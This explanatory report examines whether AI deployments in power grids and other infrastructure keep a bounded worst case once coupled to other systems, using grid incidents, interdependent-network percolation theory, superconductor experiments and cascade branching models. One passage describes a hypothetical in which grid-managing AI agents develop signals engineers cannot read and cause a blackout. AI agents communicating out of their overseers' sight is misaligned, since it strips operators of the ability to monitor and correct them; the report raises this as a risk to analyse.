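# When Contained AI Failures Spread Through Connected Infrastructure

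## What a bounded worst case is and how connected systems fail

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help run power grids, communications, transport and cloud services, and the people who deploy them often defend the choice by citing a limit on the damage. For instance, the system can only give advice, or it switches itself off when something looks wrong. These people are claiming a *bounded worst case*, a known limit on the greatest harm the deployment can do. The evidence often comes from testing the system on its own, where its failures may well be *contained*, meaning that the damage stays inside the system where it began. What must be true for the same limit to hold once the system is connected to others?

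The electricity industry uses AI for tasks such as deciding which equipment to service first and forecasting demand, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). One expert told Wilden's outlet, Utility Dive, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. That is one person's estimate, but a utility that cannot trace what the system did cannot check afterwards whether any claimed limit held.

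Testing a system on its own shows how it behaves and what it outputs, but nothing about the systems that will receive that output. A *coupling* is any link through which the state of one system changes the state of another. The effect may come from electricity, data, a recommendation, or the sudden loss of any of these. The limit on a system's worst case still holds once the system is connected to others only if whatever crosses the coupling is harmless to the receiving system in its condition at the time, and if other systems do not fail at the same moment for the same reason.

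### Five grounds for calling a deployment bounded

Claims of a bounded worst case usually rest on one of five grounds: the AI system only gives advice, its outputs are limited, it has a safe stop, it is isolated from other systems, or a human approves its actions. Each ground depends on a boundary around the system, and the people making the claim count the harm inside it.

An AI that gives *advice only* can still cause harm if an operator acts on a wrong recommendation. This ground treats the deployment as bounded because the AI can't move a switch itself. Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation on AI tools for grid operators, lists real-time guidance and support among the tools' roles, along with automating repetitive tasks. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), whose formal definition of "bounded deployment" combines several of the five grounds, describes a hypothetical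 grid company's assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network's layout. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator with little time and too many alarms accepts it because it looks like ordinary procedure. Stress on neighboring systems rises, and other tools reuse the same bad information. The scenario starts with deliberate tampering, but an out-of-date manual could start it just as well.

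*Limits on outputs* apply to each action separately. A controller may be allowed to change a setting by at most five percent at a time. Even if the software enforces that limit perfectly, it does not cover the sum of many permitted changes or the state of the equipment that receives them. A five percent increase in current could overload a power line that is already at capacity, though it would matter little on a half-loaded one.

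A *safe stop* is a design in which a system that cannot continue safely halts or disconnects. Data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on, have a similar safeguard that switches them to batteries and generators when the grid's voltage looks abnormal. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia. According to PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the mid-Atlantic United States, protective equipment cleared the fault normally, yet about 3,800 megawatts (MW) of data centers disconnected without warning. Disconnecting was the safe course for the data centers, but the grid lost nearly four percent of all demand, and both voltage and frequency jumped. PJM's operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant reliability problems.

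The harm stayed small that morning, but the transfer was the largest of its kind in PJM's experience, as Wharton (2026) noted in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. It was about two and a half times the size of similar events in July 2024 and February 2025. Incentives explain much of this. Power Magazine points out that a data center loses nothing by moving to battery power but loses a great deal if a rack of servers goes down. Its engineers therefore set the thresholds cautiously, without accounting for the harm to the grid.

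*Isolation* means that the AI system has no network connection to the equipment it could damage. This definition sets the boundary by network connections. But an isolated system still draws electricity, occupies a building, relies on staff who carry its results elsewhere, and receives updates. Thapa and colleagues count training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels as parts of an AI supply chain, and two companies with no network connection between them may share most of that supply chain.

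*Human approval* is in principle stronger than advice only, since nothing happens until a person agrees. Whether it prevents harm depends on how much that person can see and how long they have to review the action. Someone who approves a change to one substation may be unable to see the neighboring company's lines. Once the change is made, its consequences may also spread too quickly for anyone to intervene, since a power grid can lose stability within a few sixtieths of a second.

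### Four types of coupling

To find what a boundary leaves out, an engineer has to know which links cross it. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted these links into four types in a 2001 paper that much of the later work on infrastructure uses. A Penn State World Campus course reproduces their definitions.

In a *physical* coupling, material or energy passes between systems. Their example is a railway that brings coal to a power station, which supplies power to the railway. A data center that trains AI models is physically coupled to the grid, and the events of July 22 showed that each can affect the other.

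*Cyber* coupling passes information between systems. The 2001 paper gives the computerized control systems of power grids and railways as examples. An AI forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand creates this kind of coupling if a scheduling program uses it to decide which power stations to start. If the forecast is too low, the grid begins the day short of generation, even though the forecasting system reported no errors.

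*Geographic* coupling occurs when systems are in the same place, so that one event can damage them all. A bridge may carry a power line, an optical cable and a road, and damage to the bridge can cut all three. Two hospitals might buy AI services from rival vendors who both rent space in the same building, and a flood there would disable both services. This type fits the general definition of a coupling poorly because, according to the 2001 paper, the state of one system on the bridge doesn't affect the state of another.

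*Logical* coupling covers every remaining mechanism, and in practice it mostly works through human decisions. In the paper's example, cheap gasoline leads more vacationers to drive, which congests the highways. An AI system could have a similar effect on the grid. If a popular home assistant advised its users to charge their cars at eleven at night, when electricity is cheapest, and enough of them did, demand would jump at that hour even though the assistant has no connection to the grid.

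Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, write that physical links affect equipment and resources, cyber links affect operations and control, and logical links affect management decisions. They also complain that analysts have treated logical links as a catch-all for "human factors" and have rarely included them in dependency assessments. This is a problem for two of the five grounds, advice and human approval. Both work through a person's decision, so an AI system bounded in either way affects the world through the type of link that analysts have studied least.

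Links between systems differ in direction as well as type. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) quotes definitions that separate one-way links from two-way links. In a *dependency*, system B needs something from system A in order to work. In an *interdependency*, each needs something from the other. A failure in A can spread through a dependency to B, and A's designers may never be affected, but through an interdependency it can return to A. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of the mathematical models, describes failures that pass back and forth between two networks until no further part fails. A test of either network alone would miss the failures that return from the other.

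### Cascades and common-cause failures

A *cascade* is a sequence in which each failure helps to cause the next. Official definitions are narrower and vary. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure* includes one from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, that covers only power equipment that trips because lines carry too much. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid, defines a cascade as an uncontrolled successive loss of elements that spreads beyond "an area predetermined by studies." NERC's definition therefore includes a bounded worst case, because engineers work out in advance how far a disturbance should reach, and a disturbance becomes a cascade when it goes further.

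Valdez and colleagues distinguish two ways one failure can cause another. In an overload, the failed part's work shifts to its neighbors and exceeds what they can carry. In a direct dependency, a part stops because something it needs has stopped. The difference matters in practice because the final damage from overloads depends on the order in which parts fail, while in the simple dependency models it depends only on the pattern of links. For either kind, the *propagation rate* is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes.

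In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or an input, and none of them causes the others to fail. The IEC notes alongside its definition that such failures make redundancy less effective. For example, if three backup systems each fail independently on one day in a hundred, all three fail together on one day in a million. If all three run on the same AI model and a flaw in that model causes the failures, they fail together on one day in a hundred, so the second and third backups provide no extra protection.

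*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same point about a fleet of AI agents that write and deploy software. All of them use one underlying model, so a bad update to the model reaches every agent at once, and in the paper's mathematical framework, adding agents does not average out the resulting loss. It helps to remove the agents' power to do irreversible things, such as deleting a live database, or to divide that power among separate groups. This result is a theorem about a stylized fleet, and it depends heavily on the assumption that every agent reacts to the update in the same way.

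Engineers need to tell the two patterns apart because the remedies differ. Cutting a link or adding spare capacity beyond it can stop a cascade. Neither helps when two unlinked systems share a defect, and the remedy then is to make the systems different from each other. Real events can mix both patterns. In Virginia, the line fault disturbed the voltage for many data centers at once, and 2,970 MW of demand disconnected in response. Power Magazine traces this kind of joint tripping to the industry's habit of copying one reference design from campus to campus, which makes it a common-cause failure. Losing so much demand then pushed the voltage up, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect in a one-step cascade. (The two losses total somewhat more than the net drop of about 3,800 MW, and PJM's account does not explain the difference.) NERC's *Incident Review* of January 2025 had already warned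 grid operators to expect large losses of data center demand during faults that clear normally.

Several recent works argue that AI will make cascades more likely. *Expert Assessment* (2025) holds that building AI into infrastructure connects domains that used to be separate, so a local failure can spread to more of them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how AI agents that manage a grid together could cause a blackout. The agents develop ways of signaling to one another that engineers cannot read, an unforeseen disturbance upsets their coordination, and a local problem spreads across the grid. Each step is plausible, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a useful rule, written for a far larger catastrophe, that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. An experiment in which agents invent private signals,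 for example, would not show that such signals lead to a blackout.

### How a power grid stays up

Some of the best-documented cascades happened in power grids, and readers need a few facts about grids to follow the evidence. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains these facts for people outside the industry.

Electric power flows from generators to customers over every available path, and paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current) carry a larger share. Operators can influence the flows, mainly by raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others, but they cannot directly control the flow on a single line. When a line goes out of service, its power shifts to the remaining paths almost at once.

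A power line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags, and if it sags close enough to a tree, the current jumps across. Protective relays detect dangerous conditions and automatically open a switch to disconnect equipment before it is damaged. A relay is therefore a safe stop for a single piece of equipment, but when it disconnects a line, the power that line was carrying shifts to neighboring lines.

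Supply must also match demand from second to second, because a grid cannot economically store electricity in large amounts. In North America the current alternates 60 times a second. This frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when generation is too low, and large deviations can damage the generators. A sudden loss of customers, as in Virginia, therefore disturbs the grid by itself.

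Operators guard against cascades with the *N-1 rule*, under which the loss of any single major component must not cause further failures. The rule applies to the grid's current state, so once a component has failed, operators must work out the worst possible next loss and, within 30 minutes, return the grid to a state that could survive it. A few areas, such as dense cities, follow a stricter standard and can survive losing two components at once.

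If that fails, the next step is *load shedding*, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Automatic equipment does this when the frequency falls very low. In a severe disturbance, the grid may also break into islands, separate areas that each have to balance their own supply and demand. An island with too little generation sheds load or blacks out. Separation can also protect people. Most of Québec escaped the 2003 blackout because it connects to its neighbors through direct-current links, which disturbances do not cross easily. But the Task Force notes that a region that loses a generator gets no instant help across these links.

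### The same fault on two different days

Suppose that only three lines run from a power station to a city, and that each can carry up to 100 units. On a mild day each carries 60, so the city receives 180. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is within their limit, and the city still receives 180.

If another line failed now, the last one would have to carry all 180. To satisfy the N-1 rule again, the operators must bring the total down to 100 within half an hour by starting generators inside the city or, if there are none, by shedding load.

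On a hot day each line carries 70 units, 210 in total, and the same line fails in the same way. The other two now carry 105 each, so their relays disconnect them and the city loses all 210 units. If one relay acts slightly sooner, the last line carries all 210 until its relay disconnects it too. If someone had cut 10 units of demand in time, the two remaining lines would have carried exactly 100 each, and the city would have kept the other 200 units.

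The fault is the same on both days, and only the loading differs. If *n* identical lines with rating *R* each carry a load *L*, losing one line raises the load on each of the others to *nL*/(*n* − 1), so they survive if *L* is no more than *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For three lines rated at 100, that limit is about 66.7. If each line carries more than that, losing one causes the other two to fail as well.

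Real grids are more complicated. Their lines have unequal impedances, and many have a higher emergency rating, so a five percent overload may leave operators some minutes to act. Valdez and colleagues similarly caution that simplified models of this kind show how a system could behave but do not predict what a particular one will do.

Now suppose an AI scheduler decides how much power to send down the three lines. It is strictly limited to raising the load on each line by at most 10 units at a time, and never above 90. It first raises the load on each line from 50 to 60, and the city can still lose a line without harm. It then raises the load from 60 to 70, after which any single line failure blacks out the city. Both decisions are within the limits, neither overloads a line, and a test of the software alone would find no difference between them.

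## Theory of networks that need each other to work

The three power lines in the last example belonged to one network and failed because they had to carry one another's load. Failures can also spread through an interdependency, such as the one between a power station and the computer that controls it and runs on its electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models such an interdependency, and much of the later theory builds on it. In this model, two networks that would each break down gradually on their own can collapse all at once when they depend on each other.

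Researchers often motivate the model with the 2003 Italian blackout, but the model represents only nodes and links, not electricity. It can still show whether a limit that holds for each of two systems separately must also hold for the pair.

### The model step by step

*Percolation* theory is the study of how a network breaks up as it loses nodes. After a few losses, most of the remaining nodes still belong to one large *cluster*, a set of nodes that can all reach one another through links, but eventually only small clusters remain. How many nodes a network can lose before this happens depends largely on its *average degree*, *k*, the average number of links per node.

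Buldyrev and colleagues model two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. Every node in A has one partner in B, and if either partner fails, so does the other. Links within each network join nodes at random, so two neighbors in A rarely have partners that are neighbors in B.

1. A random fault removes some share of the nodes in A, and their partners in B fail too.
2. Network A breaks into clusters. Every node outside the largest cluster fails, along with its partner in B.
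3. These losses break B into clusters of its own. Because B has different links, some nodes in A's largest cluster have partners outside B's largest cluster, and those pairs fail.
4. The new losses break up A further, and the passes between the networks continue until one of them removes nothing.

The survivors form the *mutually connected cluster*. They hang together in A, and their partners hang together in B.

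Suppose that *k* is 4 and the fault removes 40% of the nodes in A. According to the paper's equations, the first pass leaves 53% of all nodes working and the second leaves 43%. The losses then get smaller, and the share falls only from 33% to 27% between the sixth pass and the tenth. But the cascade speeds up again, leaving 18% after the thirteenth pass, 11% after the fourteenth and none after the fifteenth. An observer who saw only the slowdown might think that the cascade was dying out.

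### Gradual and abrupt collapse

A short calculation explains this behavior. Let *p* be the share of nodes that the initial fault spares, and *P* the share that belongs to the large cluster at the end. In a single random network, a node belongs to the cluster if the fault spared it and at least one of its links leads into the cluster. The chance that none of its links does so is exp(−*kP*), where exp is the exponential function, so

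*P* = *p*(1 − exp(−*kP*)).

In the coupled pair, the node needs a link into the cluster in A and its partner needs one in B. The second factor therefore appears twice:

*P* = *p*(1 − exp(−*kP*))².

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When the cluster is small, a node's chance of having a link into it is roughly *kP*. In a single network, this can sustain even a very small cluster as long as *pk* is greater than 1, so the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as *p* falls to 1/*k*. In the pair, a node needs a link into the cluster in both networks, and the chance of that is roughly (*kP*)², which is tiny for a small cluster. With *k* = 4, if a cluster held 1% of nodes, about 4% of nodes would have a link into it in one network, but only about 0.15% would have links in both. That is too few to sustain the cluster, so a mutually connected cluster is either large or absent.

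The smallest *p* at which one can exist is 2.4554/*k*, and at that point it still holds 1.2564/*k* of the nodes. (The paper's abstract misprints the first constant as 2.445.) With *k* = 4, one network alone keeps a large cluster, though a shrinking one, until the fault removes 75% of its nodes. The coupled pair collapses at about 39%, and the surviving cluster falls from about 31% of nodes to zero at once. The two equations give these results for *k* = 4:

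| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network alone | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that the pair is slightly weaker than a single network, and would expect a 40% fault to do somewhat more damage than a 30% one. The most troubling feature of abrupt collapse, for anyone trying to bound the worst case, is that a record of small losses does not limit how large the next one can be.

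Even so, independent random faults would almost never remove 39% of the nodes at once. A common-cause failure could, if 40% of the nodes ran the same software. Sparser networks are much more fragile. With an average degree of 2.6, a fault that removes 6% of nodes destroys the pair, and below 2.4554 the pair has no mutually connected cluster even before anything fails. A single network needs an average degree of only 1.

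The threshold is sharp only in very large networks. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each and removed just over the critical share of nodes. Some of the randomly generated pairs kept a large cluster, while others fragmented completely. Surviving one fault near the threshold would therefore be weak evidence that a system would survive another of the same size.

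A single network with a few highly connected hubs resists random failures well, because most faults miss the hubs. In the coupled model, hubs are more vulnerable because each depends on a partner in the other network. That partner may have only one or two links, and when it fails, the hub fails too. Among networks with the same average number of links per node, those with the most unequal distribution of links collapsed soonest when coupled, although they would have ranked as the most robust if tested alone.

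### How much coupling it takes

Real networks rarely depend on each other at every node. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) therefore models a pair in which only some of the nodes in each network depend on the other. The collapse remains abrupt when many nodes are dependent but becomes gradual when few are, although even then failures still pass back and forth.

One network can depend on the other more than the other depends on it. Suppose every node in B depends on A, as every computer depends on electricity. If both are reasonably well-connected random networks with the same average degree, B collapses abruptly when more than about 21% of the nodes in A also depend on B. If the share is smaller, B shrinks gradually to nothing while A keeps a working cluster. In a system that behaved like this, a utility could cross the threshold by making substations depend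 on an AI controller one at a time, even if each installation looked the same as the one before.

Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, give a formula for the symmetric case, in which a share *q* of the nodes in each network depends on the other and random faults hit both. For random networks, the collapse is abrupt when *q* exceeds

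*q* = 1 − (√(2*k* + 1) − 1)/*k*.

For *k* = 4 the threshold is 0.5, so collapse is abrupt if more than half of the nodes are dependent. The threshold is about 0.38 for *k* = 2 and 0.64 for *k* = 10, so better-connected networks can tolerate more coupling.

The formula follows from how losses grow from one pass to the next. Let *x* be the share of a network's nodes that remain, and *g*(*x*) the share of those that belong to its largest cluster. Each pass multiplies a small extra loss by *p*²*q* times the slope of *g*. This factor plays the same role as the propagation rate. If it stays below one until the cluster has vanished, the collapse is gradual. If it reaches one while the cluster is still large, the rest of the cluster collapses at once. In a random network, the slope is steepest at the network's own breaking point, where it equals 2*k*. The threshold is the value of *q* for which the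 factor equals one at that point. Since the slope is finite, a small enough *q* always keeps the factor below one.

### Networks laid out in space

Power grids and road networks have mostly short links because distance is expensive. Bashan and colleagues represent them with a square lattice, in which each node links to its four nearest neighbors. As nodes are removed from a single lattice, its large cluster shrinks gradually, though steeply near the end, and vanishes when 59.3% of the nodes remain. Close to that point, the cluster's size varies as (*x* − 0.593)^(5/36), where *x* is the fraction of nodes remaining, and the slope of this curve grows without limit as *x* approaches 0.593. However small the share of dependent nodes, *q*, the slope multiplied by *q* becomes large enough to cause an abrupt collapse before the cluster has vanished. The threshold for coupled lattices is therefore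 zero, and any share of dependent nodes makes the collapse abrupt.

The zero in this result refers to the amount of coupling. A pair of lattices with very few dependent nodes still withstands the loss of nearly 40% of each before it collapses. When every node is dependent, the lattices collapse once each has lost about 17% of its nodes, leaving 82.6%. This 17% is not directly comparable with the 39% for random networks, where the fault hit only one of the two. Two partner nodes survive the initial faults only if neither is hit, so removing 22% from each random network has the same effect as removing 39% from one. Fully coupled lattices are therefore somewhat weaker than fully coupled random networks with the same number of links.

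The zero threshold also requires that a node can depend on a partner anywhere in the other lattice. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (2012) limits the length of these dependency links, and according to the review by Valdez and colleagues, collapse becomes abrupt only when the links can be longer than about eight lattice steps. An earlier paper, *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011), argued that coupling does not generally make collapse more abrupt, and that real networks are often local. The review in effect reconciles the two sides, since lattices whose nodes depend on partners in the same place fail gradually. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) adds that collapse is gradual when the two networks share most of their links, and gives examples of real systems with this overlap.

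Engineers can check the length of a dependency. A substation controlled by a computer in the next room has a short one. If the control software moves to a cloud data center several hundred miles away, the dependency becomes long, even though the software and its output limits are unchanged.

### Laboratory tests with superconductors

Researchers cannot repeatedly break a national grid to test a theory, so Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues built a small physical system with the same two kinds of links (*Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, 2022; published in *Nature Physics* in 2023). A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. The team made two grids of indium oxide, each with 31 strips crossing 31 others, and stacked them with a thin film between them that conducts heat but not electricity. The material is uneven, so each segment stops superconducting at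 its own temperature, and each grid as a whole stops at around 3 kelvins.

The current within each grid corresponds to the links inside a network, and the heat between the grids corresponds to the dependency links. A segment that stops superconducting heats up and warms the segment above or below it. If that segment fails too, the current in its grid shifts to other segments, some of which then fail and warm segments in the first grid.

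When the researchers ran current through one grid at a time and slowly warmed it, its resistance rose gradually. When they ran a large enough current through both, the grids lost superconductivity abruptly and together. With a small current, which produces little heat and so couples the grids only weakly, both changed gradually, much as the theory of partial coupling predicts. The coupled grids recovered only at a lower temperature than the one at which they had failed. This effect is new, since nothing recovers in the original model, and it suggests that undoing the change that caused a collapse may not restore the system.

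Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024), in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, observed the transition as it happened. Close to the critical current, the resistance hardly changed for up to thousands of seconds and then dropped suddenly. Throughout this period, each segment that switched caused, on average, one more to switch. The team measured this rate as the grids became superconducting and expects the same rate when they fail by losing superconductivity. Small samples produced too little heat to switch abruptly, so they switched gradually. If infrastructure behaved in the same way, a small pilot project could fail gradually while the full-size system failed all at once.

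The abrupt transition can also occur in a single network. In *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems*, Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025) produced it in one grid by raising the current until heat linked the grid's segments to one another. They also varied the material under the grid. At 100 microamps, a grid on glass, which traps heat, changed abruptly, while one on silicon changed gradually. At 170 microamps, the grid on silicon also changed abruptly. This is good evidence that heat causes the effect. Because the transition can occur within one network, redrawing the boundary so that both networks count as one system would not remove the danger.

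The newest study, *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026), used simulations calibrated to the experiments to vary how far heat spreads. The simulations produced the same gradual and abrupt regimes as the abstract model. But heat that spreads farther also weakens, and in two-layer simulations long-range coupling could keep the material superconducting as it warmed. In the abstract model a dependency is equally strong at any distance, so long ones are more dangerous than in these simulations.

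These four studies show that the mathematics describes at least one real material, but they cannot show that a power grid and its control computers resemble that material. One group, centered on Bar-Ilan University in Israel, produced all four studies. Its members include Shlomo Havlin, who helped create the original model.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In the original model, no node has backup power, no operator steps in, a node always fails immediately when its partner does, and faults occur at random. None of these assumptions holds for real infrastructure, and later papers have changed them one at a time.

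**Backup.** *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2016) gives some nodes an alternative supply that keeps them and the cluster around them working after they lose contact with the largest cluster. In two fully coupled random networks, equipping about 17.6% of the nodes in each is enough to prevent abrupt collapse, however many links the average node has. The required share rises with the number of networks, and the paper's formula gives about 35% for three and 55% for five. When Yuan and colleagues coupled a map of the US power grid to an artificial network with hubs and made 65% of the nodes dependent, about 2% was enough. They warn that this test covers lost connections but not overloads. The backup in the model also never runs out, unlike a battery or a tank of diesel.

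*Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro and La Rocca, 2015) tests the repair of failed nodes at the edge of the largest cluster during a cascade. If the probability of repair is above a critical value, the cascade stops and the whole system recovers. Below that value, the system collapses abruptly, and after some initial faults no amount of this repair prevents the collapse. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein, 2018) instead tests reconnecting isolated clusters to the largest one. According to Valdez and colleagues, this let the system withstand more damage and lose less when it collapsed, but the collapse was still abrupt. They see the slow middle stage of a cascade as the time to intervene, because a few repairs can then stop it. However, operators would have to recognize that stage and have time to act.

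**Certain and instant loss.** *The "weak" interdependence of infrastructure systems produces mixed percolation transitions* (Liu, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that when an airport closes, trains and buses may have room for its passengers. In the paper's model, a failed node disables only some of its partner's links, and a tolerance setting determines how many. With high tolerance, the networks fail gradually, one after another, and with low tolerance they all collapse together. At intermediate tolerance, a network with many partners collapses abruptly, while one with few partners first shrinks and then collapses. Delay doesn't have the same effect as tolerance, because the order and timing of failures don't change the outcome in these models. A slower cascade ends in the same place unless someone uses the extra time to intervene.

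Models that assume faults occur at random can underestimate the damage from floods and fires, which destroy everything in one area. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes the effects of a fault that removes all nodes within a circle. Under some conditions, a hole smaller than a critical radius stays the same size, while a larger one spreads until it has destroyed both networks. The critical radius doesn't depend on the size of the networks, so a very large system can be destroyed by the loss of a negligible share of its nodes. As of 2023, this result came from theory and simulation, and no experiment with superconductors had reproduced it.

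Another assumption, that every node outside the largest cluster fails, matters most for electricity. The islands of a divided power grid can keep running, and operators sometimes split a grid on purpose to stop a cascade. Valdez and colleagues, who include two of the model's creators, therefore write that the model cannot be applied directly to a grid and its control system. If smaller clusters can also function, the collapse tends to become gradual, and in some smart-grid models more coupling makes the grid sturdier.

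### Which limits hold up

The specific numbers no longer hold after these changes, and neither 39% nor the zero threshold for lattices describes any real system. Collapse is also not always abrupt, because backup, tolerance or short dependencies can each make it gradual. The theory therefore does not support the claim that any AI system connected to a grid could bring the whole grid down.

The theory undermines claims that a failure will stay limited when those claims rest on testing each system alone. Its variants differ on how a coupled pair fails, but in all of them the outcome depends on facts that neither separate test measures: how many nodes depend on the other system, how far they are from their partners, and how well they work without them. Anyone who claims a limit needs those facts to support it, even if the claim is true. Past incidents are also weak evidence, because small losses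 are a poor guide to larger ones unless there is independent reason to think that the system fails gradually.

In the model, a safe stop is a failure like any other, so it limits the damage only if whatever depends on the AI system can work without it. This also applies to an AI system that only gives advice. Losing the advice does little harm if operators can still run the grid without it, but if they have lost the skill or the staff to do so, the grid depends on the AI system just as other infrastructure depends on electricity.

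The theory also identifies a case in which the limit holds. Valdez and colleagues observe that if the failure of a control system never causes a part of the grid to fail, adding the control system can only make the grid more robust. If an AI deployment met this condition, the effects of its own outages would be limited, however many other systems it was connected to. But nodes in this model can only work or fail, so the condition doesn't protect against an AI system that keeps running and sends too much power down a line.

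## Theory of overload and failure passed between systems

Percolation models don't include load, so no node in them fails because a neighbor's work has shifted onto it. Engineers study overload using the propagation rate λ (lambda), the average number of failures that one failure directly causes. For a single system, λ alone determines whether cascades tend to die out. But once two systems are coupled, they can keep each other's failures going even if each has a safe λ on its own.

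### One failure causing others

The mathematics is that of a *branching process*, which scientists have also applied to family trees, epidemics and cosmic rays. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, applied it to overloaded networks such as power grids. Each failure independently causes a random number of new ones, λ on average, and each of those does the same. One initial failure therefore leads on average to λ failures in the next generation, λ² in the one after, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

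1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

The total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The total has no limit when λ is 1 or more.

These are averages, so they do not show that the worst case is bounded. Suppose the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many separate events are each unlikely. With λ at 0.5, 61% of initial failures cause nothing further, but 1.4% lead to a total of ten or more. For any λ above zero, the model has no maximum cascade size, and λ determines how rare large cascades are. When λ is well below 1, the probability of a cascade falls exponentially with its size. At λ = 1, the chance of at least *n* failures falls only as 1/√*n*, so cascades a hundred times larger are only ten times rarer. Dobson and colleagues point out that large cascades then account for much of the total risk, even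 if cost grows only in proportion to the number of failures.

The propagation rate also depends on how heavily the system is loaded. In the example of three lines serving a city, the first failure caused no others on the mild day and two on the hot day. A grid with almost no load should have a λ below 1, and one with every component at its limit would have a λ above 1, so there must be a critical load in between. Dobson and colleagues therefore propose keeping λ below a chosen maximum that is less than 1, although this means the lines carry less power.

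*An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) estimated λ in simulations of a standard 118-node test grid. λ rose from 0.19 at 90% of the base load to 0.41 at the full base load. At 130% it was only 0.44, but the typical cascade began with about 12 failed lines instead of about two. Even when λ is low, the total can be large if many parts fail at the start, because the expected total is the number of initial failures divided by 1 − λ. If a common-cause failure disables 100 parts and λ is 0.5, the expected total is 200.

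### Two systems that are stable alone

Now let system A be a power grid and system B the computers that control it. Four rates describe how failures spread:

- *a* is the average number of further failures in A that one failure in A directly causes.
- *b* is the same rate within B.
- *c* is the average number of failures in B that one failure in A directly causes.
- *d* is the average number of failures in A that one failure in B directly causes.

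Both *a* and *b* are below 1, so each system is stable by itself. Start with one failure in A and follow it around the loop. Within A it grows to an average of 1/(1 − *a*) failures. Each of these causes *c* failures in B, and each of those grows within B to 1/(1 − *b*). Finally, every failure in B causes *d* failures in A. One failure in A therefore comes back to A as an average of

*cd*/((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

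new failures. If this number is less than 1, each trip around the loop brings back less than the one before, and the cascade dies out. If it is greater than 1, the cascade tends to grow on every trip. The two systems run away together when

*cd* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Separate tests of A and B could measure the quantities on the right-hand side but not those on the left. Below the threshold, the expected total number of failures across both systems, starting from one failure in A, is (1 − *b* + *c*)/((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *cd*).

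Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5, so that one failure in either system leads to two when the systems are separate. With equal cross rates and the Poisson assumption, the results are:

| Cross rates *c* and *d* | Expected total failures from one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (isolated) | 2 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 19% |
| 0.6 | no limit | 33% |

When *c* and *d* are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, below the threshold of 0.25, and the expected total is 5 failures, with 3.1 in A and 1.9 in B. Coupling multiplies the average total by 2.5 but the chance of ten or more failures by about nine. Small increases have a large effect near the threshold, and at 0.49 the expected total is 100. At 0.6, *cd* is 0.36, and the expected total grows without limit in the model.

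Even then, about 82% of single failures die out by chance. Five in a row would all die out about 38% of the time, so an operator could easily see a run of harmless incidents in a pair of systems that is already past the threshold.

Dobson and colleagues express the same condition by putting the four rates in a matrix. The matrix's largest eigenvalue replaces λ, and the pair is at the threshold when it equals 1. In the example with cross rates of 0.3, the eigenvalue is 0.8, so the margin is 0.2. An engineer who modeled only system A would find a rate of 0.5 and think the margin was 0.5. With cross rates of 0.6, no margin is left, but the engineer would still calculate one of 0.5.

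Even if an AI control system never spreads a failure internally (*b* = 0), failures still multiply across the two systems when *cd* is greater than 1 − *a*. On a heavily loaded grid with *a* at 0.9, cross rates of 0.32 in each direction would be enough.

### One-way dependencies

If failures in B never affect A, then *d* is 0 and so is *cd*. A one-way dependency therefore cannot by itself push two stable systems past the threshold, however large *c* becomes.

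It can still spread a lot of damage. With *a* and *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.6, one failure in A leads on average to 2 failures in A and 2.4 in B, so B, which depends on A, has more failures than A, where they began. If each failure in A caused three in B, the average in B would be 12. The total would still be finite, but someone who looked only at A would count just 2 of the 14 failures.

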